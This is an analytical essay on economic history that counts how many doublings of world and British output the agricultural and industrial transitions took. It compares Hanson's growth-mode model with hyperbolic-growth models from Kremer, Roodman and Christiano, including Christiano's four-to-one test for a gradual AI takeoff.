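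Hanson's claim that the transition took less than one doubling of the earlier economy holds up fairly well. Even with the 7,000-year window, it is true as long as the forager economy took more than 7,000 years to double. De Long's population figures weakly support it. They rise from four million in 10,000 BC to five million in 5000 BC, or one doubling every 15,500 years, but the figures are so small and so rounded that the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. The estimate of a hundredth of a doubling is much less secure, because it assumes that the average growth rate over two million years still applied just before farming.

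### The output count

Counting the doublings in output requires only the number of people at the start and end of the window, not the forager doubling time, because population can stand in for world product this early in history.

In De Long's table, population grows from four million in 10,000 BC to 14 million in 3000 BC, or 1.8 doublings. About 1.5 of those come after 5000 BC, which is why the transition comes so late in Hanson's curve. Discover magazine puts the population just before farming began at six million, which would lower the total to 1.2 doublings.

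Another set of world estimates, HYDE, implies more growth. Zahid and colleagues fitted a steady growth rate to its figures from 12,000 to 2,000 years ago and got 0.043% a year, give or take 0.011. At that rate, there would be 4.3 doublings in the 7,000 years from 10,000 to 3000 BC, with a range of 3.2 to 5.5.

HYDE's compilers put the error on each of their early population figures at 100%. If De Long's figures have the same error, each might be about twice or half the true value, which is an error of one doubling. If the errors at the two dates are independent, they combine to about 1.4 doublings, so De Long's 1.8 doublings could be anything from 0.4 to 3.2. The two series barely overlap even with these wide margins.

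As in Hanson's model, the old mode's growth rate has little effect on the number of doublings. Suppose that over 2,500 years growth rises evenly from the foragers' rate to the farmers' rate of one doubling every 900 years. Output then doubles 1.4 times if the foragers' doubling time was 230,000 years, 1.6 times if it was 7,000 and 2.1 times if it was 1,700.

World product therefore probably doubled between one and five times while farming took over. This gives some support to Christiano's description of the change as gradual, although at the lower estimates the economy may have grown only modestly before reaching its new pace.

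The number of doublings also has an upper limit that doesn't depend on when the transition began or ended. De Long's population figures rise from four million in 10,000 BC to 425 million in 1500, which is 6.7 doublings in 11,500 years. Even if the transition had lasted that whole time, output could not have doubled much more than seven times. The average pace of one population doubling every 1,700 years matches what Zahid and colleagues found, so they and Hanson disagree about whether growth started out slower and then sped up.

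## How many doublings did the industrial transition take?

World product doubled about four times between 1700 and 1950, while the world economy moved from near farming's growth rate to near industry's. Those 250 years were a little over a quarter of the time a farming economy took to double. Records of this transition are far better than those of the start of farming, but counts of its doublings still vary several-fold, depending on the dates chosen, whether they cover Britain or the whole world, and whether they measure total output or output per person.

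### The world's doublings since the year 1000

In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano lists how long each doubling of world product took over the last two thousand years. The first took 1,000 years and ended in 1000. Later ones took 600 years (ending in 1570), 200 (1765), 100 (1860), 40 (1900), 40 (1940), 20 (1960), 15 (1975) and 20 (1995). Anyone can check the list against De Long's table by starting from the figure for 1000, $131 billion, and finding when output reached $262 billion, $524 billion and so on.

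Christiano used De Long's "ex-Nordhaus" series, which leaves out the allowance for new kinds of goods. The label refers to the economist William Nordhaus, whose work De Long cites in support of the allowance. De Long made the allowance fourfold based on a rough argument that about three-quarters of world spending now goes to things that did not exist in 1800. A factor of four is two doublings, so the choice of series can change the count of output doublings by up to two.

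Christiano trusted the ex-Nordhaus figures, which leave out the allowance, more for comparisons across centuries. They also show a smaller rise in growth after 1800. In the preferred series, growth rises from 0.6% a year between 1750 and 1800 to 1.4% between 1800 and 1850. Without the allowance, it rises only to 0.75%. About half of the preferred series' growth between 1800 and 1850 therefore comes from De Long's decision to start the allowance in 1800.

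Christiano's list ended with a doubling that had already lasted more than 20 years and was still unfinished. A reader objected that world product had risen from $33 trillion in 1995 to $78 trillion in 2014, which is more than a doubling in 19 years. Christiano called this a good catch and suggested that the ex-Nordhaus series grows more slowly than reported GDP. The reader's two figures also seem to be in different years' dollars. The first matches De Long's estimate in 1990 dollars, while the second is close to world output in 2014 dollars, so part of the increase is inflation. Inflation-adjusted World Bank estimates imply that this doubling ran from about 1996 to 2016, so the missing entry in the list is another 20 years.

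Between the 600-year doubling and the 15-year one, the list has five others, which took 200, 100, 40, 40 and 20 years. Christiano reads the sequence as a gradual speed-up. World product grew 32-fold from 1570 to 1960, a period only 0.43 times as long as a farming doubling time. With De Long's allowance for new goods, world product doubled 6.6 times over the same period.

### The list from Maddison's figures

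The main alternative to De Long's series is Angus Maddison's work, which researchers at the University of Groningen continue as the Maddison Project. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (What We Owe the Future, 2023) treats these two as the only long-run estimates of world growth that come close to best practice.

The two series are less independent than they look, because Maddison drew heavily on a population atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for the years before 1500, and many of De Long's population figures go back to the same book. By 2014, when Equitable Growth reprinted his 1998 estimates, De Long no longer fully stood by them and wrote that it was time to update them.

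Our World in Data publishes the newest version of the Maddison series, which takes growth before 1820 from Maddison's own database, growth from 1820 to 1990 from the Maddison Project's 2023 update, and later figures from the World Bank. Bolt and van Zanden (2025) describe the update in *Maddison‐style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*. According to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita*, the update has close to 2,800 data points for the preindustrial period, compared with 158 in Maddison's original. But these data points are for individual countries, and the estimates for whole regions start only in 1820, so the new research has not yet changed the world total for earlier centuries.

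In billions of 1990 dollars, Maddison's world GDP totals are about 105 for the year 1, 120 for 1000, 248 for 1500, 371 for 1700, 694 for 1820, 1,110 for 1870, 2,733 for 1913 and 5,336 for 1950. The table compares the doublings these totals imply with those in the ex-Nordhaus series. Both sets of dates are interpolated, so they are less exact than they look.

| Doubling since 1000 | Ex-Nordhaus: ended | Ex-Nordhaus: years taken | Maddison: ended | Maddison: years taken |
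|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1568 | 568 | 1480 | 480 |
| Second | 1765 | 197 | 1750 | 270 |
| Third | 1859 | 94 | 1855 | 105 |
| Fourth | 1901 | 42 | 1896 | 41 |
| Fifth | 1940 | 39 | 1932 | 36 |
| Sixth | 1960 | 20 | 1958 | 26 |
| Seventh | 1975 | 15 | 1972 | 14 |
| Eighth | 1996 | 21 | 1995 | 23 |

From 1750 on, the two lists never differ by more than 15 years, and both have five doublings between the very long first doubling and the short seventh. They differ a good deal before 1750, when Maddison's estimates show the world economy growing faster from 1000 to 1500 than in the other list, and more slowly over the next two centuries.

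De Long's and Maddison's estimates differ most in the first millennium. In De Long's series, world product almost doubled between the years 1 and 1000, and this is the first entry on Christiano's list. In Maddison's, it grew by only 14%, partly because Maddison starts with about 226 million people and De Long with 170 million. Averaged over the years 1 to 1500, world product doubled about every 900 years in De Long's series and every 1,200 in Maddison's. The 900-year figure agrees with Hanson's doubling time for farming, as expected, since Hanson used De Long's data.

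The 2023 update seems to require little revision after 1820. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024) reports that output per person rose by 1,271% between 1820 and 2020, which is 3.8 doublings. World population grew from about 1.04 billion to 7.8 billion, which adds 2.9 doublings, for a total of 6.7 doublings of world product. Maddison's older totals give the same number when extended to 2020. The choice of price year also seems to matter little here. An OECD chapter on GDP per person compared several ways of projecting output backwards and concluded that Maddison's 1990 prices still give the most plausible results.

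### Britain's doublings

Britain industrialised first, and its records go back much further than those of most countries. *British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry, 2022) gives growth rates for England from the 1270s to 1700, Great Britain from 1700 to 1870 and the United Kingdom after that.

Broadberry and co-authors built the figures up to 1870 from estimates of what each part of the economy produced. For crops, they multiplied the area under each crop by its yield, using yields from the accounts of medieval manors, lists of goods that farmers left at death, and later farm accounts. No such records cover 1492 to 1553, so for those years they estimated how much food people would have bought at the wages and prices of the time. For industry, they used sources such as customs records for wool and cloth and tax receipts for tin. The estimates for services are the weakest, because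 the researchers assumed that housing and domestic service grew in line with population.

English output grew by 0.22% a year from the 1270s to 1700, or one doubling every 315 years. British output grew by 0.49% a year from 1700 to the 1750s, 1.21% from the 1750s to the 1800s, and 2.08% from the 1800s to the 1850s. For the 1850s to 1870, the paper's table gives 0.12%, which must be a misprint for 2.12%, because the growth rates for population and output per person add up to 2.12%.

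Applying these rates from 1600 gives a British version of Christiano's list. Output doubled by about 1720, and again by 1798, 1835, 1868, 1905 and 1952. The doublings took roughly 120, 80, 35, 35, 35 and 45 years. Britain therefore reached its modern pace early in the nineteenth century and has stayed near it, with growth averaging 1.9% a year between 1870 and 2018.

The start of the speed-up is harder to date. If the old rate was 0.22% and the new one 2%, and the transition starts when growth is 10% of the way up, it starts at 0.4%. English growth was at or above that level in every half-century from the 1450s on, but much of the early growth was recovery from the Black Death. England's population fell from 4.8 million in 1348 to 1.9 million in 1450, and did not regain its earlier peak until the first half of the seventeenth century. A start between 1600 and 1750 seems more reasonable. Between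 a start in that range and an end around 1830, when growth came within 10% of the new rate, British output went through 1.6 to 2.9 doublings.

The growth rate before industrialisation is disputed. In *Growth or stagnation?*, Clark argues that English farm output cannot have grown fourfold between 1270 and 1870, as the Broadberry figures imply it did. Clark's tests include checking whether the harvest of 1300 would have given the whole labour force enough work, and whether output per farm worker exceeded what such workers earned in a year. If Clark is right, the economy's doubling time before industrialisation was longer than the Broadberry figures suggest, so the transition lasted fewer of these doubling times.

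### How fast was the Industrial Revolution?

Historians often date the Industrial Revolution to 1760–1830. In older estimates, the British economy grew quickly in those years. Charles Feinstein's 1981 figures show output growing by 1.1% a year from 1760 to 1800 and 2.7% a year from 1801 to 1831, or about 1.8 doublings over the seventy years.

Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley lowered these rates, which were too high partly because of Walther Hoffmann's index of industrial production. The industries Hoffmann had data for made up only 56% of industrial output (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870*, 2010), and he scaled all of them up to represent the whole. They included cotton and iron, which grew far faster than other industries, so the scaling nearly doubled the weight of these two.

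Suppose, for example, that cotton and iron make up 20% of industry and grow by 5% a year, while everything else grows by 1%. Industry as a whole then grows by 1.8% a year. If the data cover only 56% of industry, including all cotton and iron, scaling up every covered industry equally to represent the whole raises the weight of cotton and iron from 20% to 36%, and measured growth rises to 2.4%. Crafts and Harley scaled up only the other industries, because they thought the missing trades were more like these than like cotton.

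*Output growth and the British industrial revolution* (Crafts and Harley, 1992) gives revised growth rates of 0.64% a year for 1760–1780, 1.38% for 1780–1801 and 1.90% for 1801–1830. Broadberry and colleagues get 0.81%, 1.54% and 1.69%. Both sets come to 1.4 doublings, about 0.4 fewer than Feinstein's count. If output grew less after 1760 than historians had thought, the economy must have been larger in 1760, and some of the growth they had placed after that date must have come earlier.

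### When productivity began to grow

Output can rise because there are more workers or because each worker, acre and machine produces more. Economists call the second source total factor productivity. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates it for England from 1250 to 1870 without using output figures. The paper relies mainly on the wages of unskilled building workers, adjusted for prices, and the size of the population.

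The method relies on land being fixed. When more people work the same land, each additional worker adds less, and wages fall. In logarithms, the simplest version is

wage = constant + productivity − α × population

Here α measures how strongly a larger population pushes wages down. The Black Death makes it possible to estimate α because plague cut the population for reasons that had little to do with wages. Once α is known, any change in wages not explained by population must come from productivity.

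Between 1300 and 1450 the English population halved and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown over that period, the same number of workers would have earned more in 1630. During the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together, as they would if productivity were growing.

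Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity did not grow before 1600. It then grew by 2% a decade until 1800 and by 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. Those rates correspond to doubling times of about 350 and 140 years. By 1850 productivity was 95% higher than in 1500, just short of one doubling. Total output doubled about three and a half times between 1600 and 1850, so most of its growth came from more people, more capital and a change in the role of land.

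That change in the role of land also affects how sharp the transition looks. Steam power let people get energy from coal instead of wood and animal feed, which both need land. Rents rose only modestly after 1760 even though labour and capital grew enormously, so the researchers infer that land was becoming much less important in production. When they leave this decline out of the model, they find a much larger jump in productivity growth in 1810.

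The starting date of 1600 has changed less between versions of the paper than the estimated growth rates. A draft quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) estimates that productivity grew by 4% a decade between 1600 and 1810. Another draft of *When Did Growth Begin?* estimates 3% a decade up to 1760 and 6% from 1770 to 1860. The published paper halves the 2021 draft's estimate for the first phase and returns the start of the second phase from 1770 to 1810.

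### How the choices change the counts

The table gives both counts for three periods. For total output, it uses old doubling times of 900 years for the world and 315 years for Britain. For output per person, it uses 4,400 years for the world, based on De Long's figures for the years 1 to 1500, and 385 years for Britain, based on growth of 0.18% a year between the 1270s and 1700. The world figures come from the ex-Nordhaus series and the British figures from Broadberry. In the columns for output per person, the output count is the number of times output per person doubled.

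| Window | Place | Total output: old-mode count | Total output: output count | Per person: old-mode count | Per person: output count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1600–1870 | Britain | 0.86 | 4.1 | 0.70 | 1.6 |
| 1600–1870 | World | 0.30 | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0.8 |
| 1760–1830 | Britain | 0.22 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.6 |
| 1760–1830 | World | 0.08 | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 1700–1950 | Britain | 0.79 | 5.1 | 0.65 | 2.1 |
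| 1700–1950 | World | 0.28 | 3.9 | 0.06 | 1.8 |

The number of doublings in output depends most on the period chosen. Widening it from 1760–1830 to 1700–1950 more than triples the count for Britain's total output and raises the world's more than fivefold. Measuring Britain instead of the world multiplies the count by at most about two for total output and about three for output per person. Measuring total output instead of output per person usually multiplies the count by two or three.

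The short window, from 1760 to 1830, is a poor choice for counting doublings. British output was already growing by more than 1% a year in the second half of the eighteenth century, and it grew by 2.4% a year between 1830 and 1870. World product grew by only about 0.7% a year between 1760 and 1830, a fifth of its modern rate, so the world had barely begun the transition by 1830.

For the world, 1700–1950 fits the 10% and 90% marks best. World growth passed 0.4% a year around 1700 and 3.2% around 1950. Those dates are also close to the 1696–1961 window in Hanson's four-term sum. Between 1700 and 1950, world product doubled 3.9 times in the ex-Nordhaus series, 3.8 times in Maddison's and 5.4 times in De Long's preferred series. The old-mode count, which is the number of doublings those 250 years would have held at the farming-era rate, is 0.28 with a farming doubling time of 900 years and 0.21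 with Maddison's 1,200.

For Britain, the old-mode count depends heavily on which years are used to measure old-mode growth. The 315-year doubling time includes the seventeenth century, which a window starting in 1600 counts as part of the transition. If the old mode ends in the 1600s instead, output doubled only about every 650 years, and the count for 1600–1870 falls from 0.86 to 0.42. If it ends in the 1500s, there is no doubling time, because plague had left the English economy about a quarter smaller than in the 1270s. England's baseline is much less stable than the whole world's because England lost half its people partway through the old mode.

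### Why the transition took longer for the world

As with farming, the transition took longer worldwide than in a typical place, because places changed at different times. Suppose growth takes 80 years to speed up in every country, but the last country starts 150 years after the first. World growth then takes up to 230 years to rise by the same amount.

Each country contributes to world growth in proportion to the size of its economy, and Britain's was too small to raise world growth much. England had about 9 million of the world's 900 million people in 1800. British output per person was about three times the world average, so England produced roughly 3% of world product. Growth of 2% a year there added only about 0.06 percentage points to world growth.

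Other countries followed at very different times, and some became poorer first. In figures collected by Broadberry and colleagues, India's output per person fell by a quarter between 1600 and 1850, while Britain's more than doubled. *GDP per capita since 1820* (Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden, 2014) estimates that the richest countries were about five times as rich as the poorest in 1820 and more than thirty times as rich in 1950. The gap could widen that much only because industrial growth had reached some countries and not others.

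If Britain's transition ran from 1700 to 1830, it took 130 years and two doublings, while the world's took 250 years and nearly four doublings. Part of the difference is that the world's transition ended at a higher growth rate. Countries that industrialised later could borrow existing technology and grow faster than Britain ever had, which helped push world growth above 3% a year. World growth had already reached about 2%, Britain's modern rate, by the last quarter of the nineteenth century. If the world's transition is instead taken to end at that rate, around 1890, world product doubled only 2.2 times, much the same as in Britain.

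The world count is the right one for comparing industry with farming, since the farming estimates also cover the whole world. Britain's two doublings are a better guide to how quickly a single economy can change, though Britain had to invent much of what later countries could copy.

### Why output per person has no clear old doubling time

In *The World Economy* (2003), Maddison notes that economic growth before 1820 was largely "extensive", meaning that the population grew while output per person stayed about the same. Total output therefore had a doubling time even when living standards hardly changed, but output per person had no stable doubling time.

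The number of old-mode doublings in 1700–1950 depends on the period used to measure earlier growth. In the ex-Nordhaus series, average income was $404 in the year 1, $494 in 1000, $331 in 1300 and $512 in 1500. Growth from the year 1 to 1500 implies a doubling time of 4,400 years, which gives a count of 0.06. Growth from 1000 to 1500 implies 9,700 years and a count of 0.03, while growth from 1300 to 1500 implies 320 years and a count of 0.8. Income fell between 1000 and 1300, so that period gives no doubling time and no count.

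Better data would help only a little, because when growth is close to zero, a small error in the rate makes a large difference to the doubling time. Income doubles every 7,000 years at 0.01% annual growth and every 700 years at 0.1%, and nobody can measure medieval incomes precisely enough to tell those rates apart. De Long inferred incomes before 1820 from population growth, and also published a series that holds income at $115 a year until 1500. In that series the old economy's income never doubles, so a transition of any length lasts zero old-mode doublings.

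England's 385-year doubling time has the same weakness, though it looks firmer. Most of the growth came in two bursts, from the 1350s to the 1400s, when plague left more land for each survivor, and from the 1650s to 1700. Between the 1400s and the 1650s, output per person grew by only about 0.05% a year, which would double it every 1,400 years. At that older rate, the period from 1700 to 1950 spans 0.18 doubling times instead of 0.65. Counting the doublings in output itself avoids this problem because it uses only the levels in 1700 and 1950. Output per person doubled about twice in Britain over that period and slightly less than twice worldwide.

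## Were there separate growth modes, or one long acceleration?

Counting in doublings of the old growth mode requires an earlier economy that grew at a roughly steady rate. If growth had been speeding up all along, the old doubling time would depend on which century we measured it in, and so would the count.

Farming probably brought a break in growth, although the population figures for that time are very poor. The case for a break at industrialisation is weaker. Growth sped up over several doublings during that period, somewhat more sharply than one smooth acceleration since 10,000 BC would predict. Growth has slowed since the 1960s, which is the best evidence against a continuing acceleration.

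### History measured in doublings

Christiano argues that if we measure time in doublings, about half of history falls within the rapid speed-ups around farming and industry. By this measure, rapid speed-ups are about as normal as the slower ones between them, and there is no long steady state for them to interrupt.

By Hanson's figures, the transitions to farming and industry account for a fifth to two-fifths of all doublings in world product, so "about half" is generous. World product has doubled about 26 times in two million years, or about 24 times without the allowance for new goods. It doubled between one and five times during the farming transition and about four times during the industrial one. To get near half, we have to assume five doublings for farming and extend the industrial transition to cover 1570 to 1975. Even a fifth is a large share, though, because the two transitions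 cover well under 1% of the two million years.

### The four-to-one test

In 2018 Christiano proposed a test of gradual growth that doesn't need an earlier growth mode for comparison. He defined a "slow takeoff" for AI as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. More generally, growth is gradual if any doubling in n years follows a complete doubling in 4n years or less.

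For AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), researchers ran this test on estimates of world product that come mostly from De Long. They found two apparent failures:

- Between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in 1,000 years, but it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
- Between 10,000 and 4000 BC, output doubled in 6,000 years, with no sign of an earlier doubling within 24,000. In the previous 15,000 years it had grown by only a third of the amount needed to double, so a doubling at that pace would have taken about 45,000 years.

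Both failures concern the switch to farming, while industrialisation passes. In the ex-Nordhaus series, the biggest drop in doubling time from one doubling to the next is from 568 years to 197, a factor of 2.9. In Maddison's figures, the biggest drop is a factor of 2.6.

One case nearly fails the test. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but not in the 1,200 years before. The case passes only because output had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200, before a decline. AI Impacts treats this as a different kind of case because part of the later growth made up for the earlier fall.

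The farming failures are only as reliable as the population figures behind them. If the world's population doubled about every 1,600 years from 10,000 BC onwards, as a steady rate fitted to the HYDE estimates implies, then growth did not suddenly change between 4000 and 3000 BC. The sudden change would have to come earlier, when there is even less evidence.

### A model without modes

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) offers a reason why growth might speed up without a change of mode. A larger population has more inventors, and many people can use the same idea at once, so technology improves faster. While most people live near subsistence, better technology in turn increases the population. If technology improves at a rate proportional to population, and population keeps up with technology, then the population's growth rate is proportional to its size.

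In support, Kremer compares societies that had no contact with one another for thousands of years. Those that started with more people had faster technological change and population growth. There are few such societies, but comparing them tests the mechanism separately from the shape of the world curve.

A more general version of the model is

dY/dt = aY^(1+B)

Suppose the growth rate of output or population, Y, is aY^B, where a is a constant and B measures how strongly growth depends on size. If B is 0, the growth rate never changes and growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever Y does, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. For any B above 0, the doublings keep getting shorter and their lengths add up to a finite time, so Y becomes infinite on a definite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated that date for world population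 as 13 November 2026. Real growth has to leave such a curve eventually, but it could follow one for a long time first.

AI Impacts found that growth rates in De Long's series rise roughly in proportion to the size of the economy, which would put B near 1. Kremer's regressions on population give 1.03 and 1.22. Roodman's estimate for world product since 10,000 BC is lower, at 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. His estimates range from 0.43 to 0.63 depending on whether he includes earlier dates and how many recent years he uses. Raising or lowering all the early figures by their stated margins of error moves his preferred estimate only to 0.62 or 0.49.

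### How long a hyperbolic speed-up takes

Suppose growth starts at the rate g and ends r times as fast. Because the growth rate is proportional to Y^B, output has to grow by a factor of r^(1/B), so

output count = log₂(r) / B

The time comes from a convenient property of the hyperbolic curve, which is that its doubling time falls by the same amount every year. That amount is B × ln 2, or 0.38 years per year when B is 0.55. The initial doubling time is ln 2 / g, and it has to fall to 1/r of that. Dividing the required fall by the yearly fall, and then by the initial doubling time, gives

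length in initial doubling times = (1 − 1/r) / (B ln 2)

The table uses a 60-fold speed-up, which takes the doubling time from 900 years to 15.

| B | Source of the value | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Initial doubling times | Output doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | Roodman, lowest | 74% | 3.3 | 13.7 |
| 0.55 | Roodman, preferred | 68% | 2.6 | 10.7 |
| 0.63 | Roodman, highest | 65% | 2.3 | 9.4 |
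| 1.03 | Kremer, lower | 49% | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| 1.22 | Kremer, higher | 43% | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| 2.00 | Limit of the four-to-one test | 25% | 0.7 | 3.0 |

In the economy in the last row, every doubling takes exactly a quarter as long as the one before. This economy just passes Christiano's test for a gradual change, but it also meets Hanson's standard for an abrupt one, because it speeds up 60-fold in less than one initial doubling time. Both results hold for any B between about 1.4 and 2.

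With Roodman's B of 0.55, the speed-up takes 2.6 initial doubling times, and output doubles 10.7 times. The actual industrial transition, measured from 1700 to 1950, took 0.28 initial doubling times, and output doubled 3.9 times. The actual transition looks about nine times as sharp when measured in initial doubling times and almost three times as sharp when measured in doublings of output.

Most of that gap comes from where the counting starts. By 1700 world growth was already about 0.4% a year, five times the average for the farming era. The hyperbolic curve takes 1,900 of its 2,300 years to make that first fivefold increase. It then takes about 400 years and 5.5 doublings to go from 0.4% to 3.2%, the rate the world reached around 1950. The world took 250 years and 3.9 doublings, roughly a third less. A B of about 0.8 would match the actual acceleration.

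We can also start measuring the real economy earlier. From the year 1 to 1975, world product doubled about eight times, and the length of a doubling fell from about 1,000 years to 15. That period lasted 2.2 farming doubling times. These figures are not far from the hyperbola's 10.7 doublings in 2.6 old-mode doubling times. The count of old-mode doubling times is 0.28 if the slow growth before 1700 was a separate mode, and above 2 if it was the early part of a single acceleration.

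Farming is harder to fit on the curve. If foragers doubled every 230,000 years, a B of 0.55 would spread the speed-up over about 600,000 years and 14 doublings, compared with one to five doublings in the population estimates. If they doubled every 7,000 years, the speed-up would take about 16,000 years and 5.4 doublings. The second case is much closer to the evidence, but 16,000 years is still longer than the 2,500 to 7,000 years that archaeology suggests.

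### What the early figures can show

Growth should have been roughly steady between the two transitions if there were separate modes, and should have risen if there was one long acceleration. De Long's population figures show neither pattern.

| Period | Population, in millions | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–1000 BC | 4 to 50 | 2,500 years |
| 1000 BC to the year 1 | 50 to 170 | 570 years |
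| 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 1,600 years |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 730 years |
| 1500–1750 | 425 to 720 | 330 years |

Growth appears to accelerate when averaged over longer periods. The population doubled every 1,850 years on average between 10,000 BC and the year 1, then every 1,130 years until 1500. But this depends on the estimate of 170 million people in the year 1. With Maddison's figure of 226 million instead, the two averages become 1,720 and 1,650 years, and the acceleration almost disappears.

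Garfinkel criticizes the early data more broadly in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. He traces Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also fitted the hyperbolic equation to population data ending in 1700 and got a B between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, so these data are consistent with both steady exponential growth and a mild acceleration.

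In a comment on the essay, Christiano accepted that the figure for the year 1 could easily be wrong by enough to remove the evidence of acceleration before 1500. He did not think this favoured separate modes, because one of the main arguments against acceleration, the slow growth between the year 1 and 1500, relied on the same bad figures. Without them, he wrote, we are left with whatever we believed beforehand.

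The data for the foraging era are even weaker. Hanson's population estimates show foragers growing at about the same rate for two million years, as expected of a single growth mode. But Roodman found a likely arithmetical error behind one of these estimates, which puts the population around 750,000 BC at half a million. The original paper multiplies an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometres by 0.28 people per square kilometre, which gives about 9.65 million people, not half a million. When Roodman wrote to the paper's author, Kenneth Weiss, he readily assumed that it contained a mistake.

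Roodman uses older guesses by Edward Deevey, who put the population at 125,000 in one million BC, one million in 300,000 BC and 3.3 million in 25,000 BC. These imply doubling times of 233,000 years, then 158,000, then about 58,000 in the last period before farming. Hanson's figures show a steady mode while Deevey's show an acceleration, and neither set is good enough to settle the question.

### Which model fits better?

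The best-fitting hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004, has an average error of 10% on Hanson's data, compared with 1.8% for his sum of four exponentials. Christiano objects that a model with many more parameters should fit much better even if it is wrong. The sum has eight parameters (a size and a growth rate for each term), while a hyperbola has at most three.

The objection is sound, but it doesn't explain a gap this large. Statisticians often compare models with the Bayesian information criterion, which favours a smaller squared error and penalises each extra parameter. Taken at face value, Hanson's average errors imply that the hyperbola's squared error is about 31 times that of the sum of exponentials. With 54 data points, the sum of exponentials gains about 185 (54 × ln 31) for its closer fit and loses about 20 (5 × ln 54) for its five extra parameters. Even if correlation between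 neighbouring errors left the equivalent of only ten independent data points, the gain would still exceed the penalty, by about 34 to 12.

A more serious problem is that Hanson's hyperbola leaves out chance. If a plague or a bad climate sets back a hyperbolic economy, the economy reaches every later stage late, and a fixed curve will fit it poorly for centuries afterwards. Roodman's version adds random shocks with lasting effects, and he judges it by how well it predicts each observation from the one before. Christiano had fitted curves to simulated histories of this kind, and reported that a series of separate exponentials often appears to fit them well too, even though the simulated process contains no modes.

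Roodman's model does well on this test for world product since 10,000 BC, with most observations falling near the middle of the predicted range, but its errors follow a pattern. Output comes out higher and higher in the range in 1820, 1870 and 1913, then lower at every step since 1960. Independent shocks would seldom produce two such runs. When Roodman fitted the model only to data up to 1700, it gave output as high as that of 1820 about a one-in-ten chance.

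The model does much worse when the data include the foraging era. Fitted to the last million years, it gives humanity a 98% chance of never taking off, and growth took off in only one of 99 simulated histories. Roodman prefers to start the data in 10,000 BC, partly because he thinks the development of language changed how technology grows. His preferred estimate therefore provides little evidence about whether farming started a separate growth mode.

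### The case for separate phases

Garfinkel leans towards a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution, partly for reasons that don't depend on world totals. China had something like 30 times Britain's population and comparable technology, so it should have industrialised first if the number of inventors mattered most. Obstacles other than population size can also hold growth down for decades. North Korea's growth, for example, may have been about a tenth of South Korea's for much of its history. Before coal, almost all energy came from plants, through food, animal feed or firewood, which limited how much each person could use.

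Christiano replied that a long list of causes makes a sudden change less likely, unless they all changed together. Garfinkel thinks many of them did, within a few centuries, and that some set off others. He cites, for example, the economic historian Robert Allen's account, in which trade raised English wages, high wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them affordable to run. Garfinkel claims only that a phase change is at least about as plausible as the hyperbolic view.

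They disagree less about farming. Christiano accepts that if people lived first by foraging and later by farming, growth could change suddenly once farming became a large source of food.

In 2022, the AI researcher Ege Erdil argued that growth came in separate phases. Erdil's evidence included the many social changes that came with industry, such as falling birth rates and growing cities. It also included roughly two centuries of steady growth in output per person in Britain and the United States, because a hyperbolic economy should not have grown steadily for so long.

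One commenter answered that British growth had not been steady. Output per person rose from £2,300 in 1800 to £4,900 in 1900 and £24,400 in 2000, or 1.1 doublings in the first century and 2.3 in the second. The commenter admitted that a hyperbolic model would have predicted a larger increase. In another set of figures, the British economy grew 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781, a period that started well before the seventeenth century, when Erdil thought the new phase began. Some of that growth was recovery from the plague, but Erdil accepted it as evidence for a smoother change and concluded that the picture was less clear than it had seemed.

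Erdil also suggested comparing the models by checking whether output grows more than eightfold, or three doublings, in the same number of years as the latest doubling took. On a hyperbola with a B of 0.55 it never does, because the next three doublings take about one and a half times as long as the one before them. Output always grows by more than eightfold in that time if B is above 0.88.

The ex-Nordhaus series meets Erdil's condition twice on the way to industrialisation. The doubling that ended in 1568 took 568 years, longer than the next three combined (333 years), and the one that ended in 1765 took 197 years, against 175 for the next three. The doubling that ended in 1859 narrowly misses the condition, at 94 years against 101. These results count against a smooth curve with Roodman's B, but a smooth curve with a B near Kremer's would also meet the condition, so they don't show that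 there was a separate phase.

No single value of B seems to describe the whole record. Population data suggest that B was between −0.2 and 0.5 before 1700, and it was about 0.8 between 1700 and 1950. This gives some support to the idea that growth changed with industrialization. But a change that takes a few centuries and about four doublings is gradual by Christiano's standard, whether or not we call it a new phase. The argument over modes affects the old-mode count far more than the output count.

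### The slowdown since the 1960s

The doubling of world product that ended in 1975 took 15 years, and the two since have each taken about 20. On a hyperbola with a B of 0.55, the doublings after 1975 would have taken about 10, 7 and 5 years, and output would have become infinite by 2007.

The present slowdown is unusually long when measured in doublings, though it is only decades old. World product has doubled more than three times since 1960 without growth speeding up. The closest precedent is the slow growth between the years 1 and 1500, when world product doubled fewer than two times.

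The modern slowdown is awkward for Christiano, who argues that we should weigh evidence by doublings. If growth tends to speed up once every few doublings, we learn little from a thousand years without acceleration in antiquity, because the economy doubled only about once. By the same reasoning, we learn quite a lot from six decades without acceleration in the modern economy. He accepts that the slowdown makes continued stagnation more likely than the long-run pattern alone would suggest, though in 2020 he still thought acceleration would probably resume.

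In Roodman's model, the slowdown can only be a run of bad luck. The model bases growth on the size of the economy, not on recent growth, so it keeps predicting a rebound. Starting from output in 2019, its median date for infinite output is 2047. A smooth hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2047, with a B of 0.55, would already have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, more than double the actual rate.

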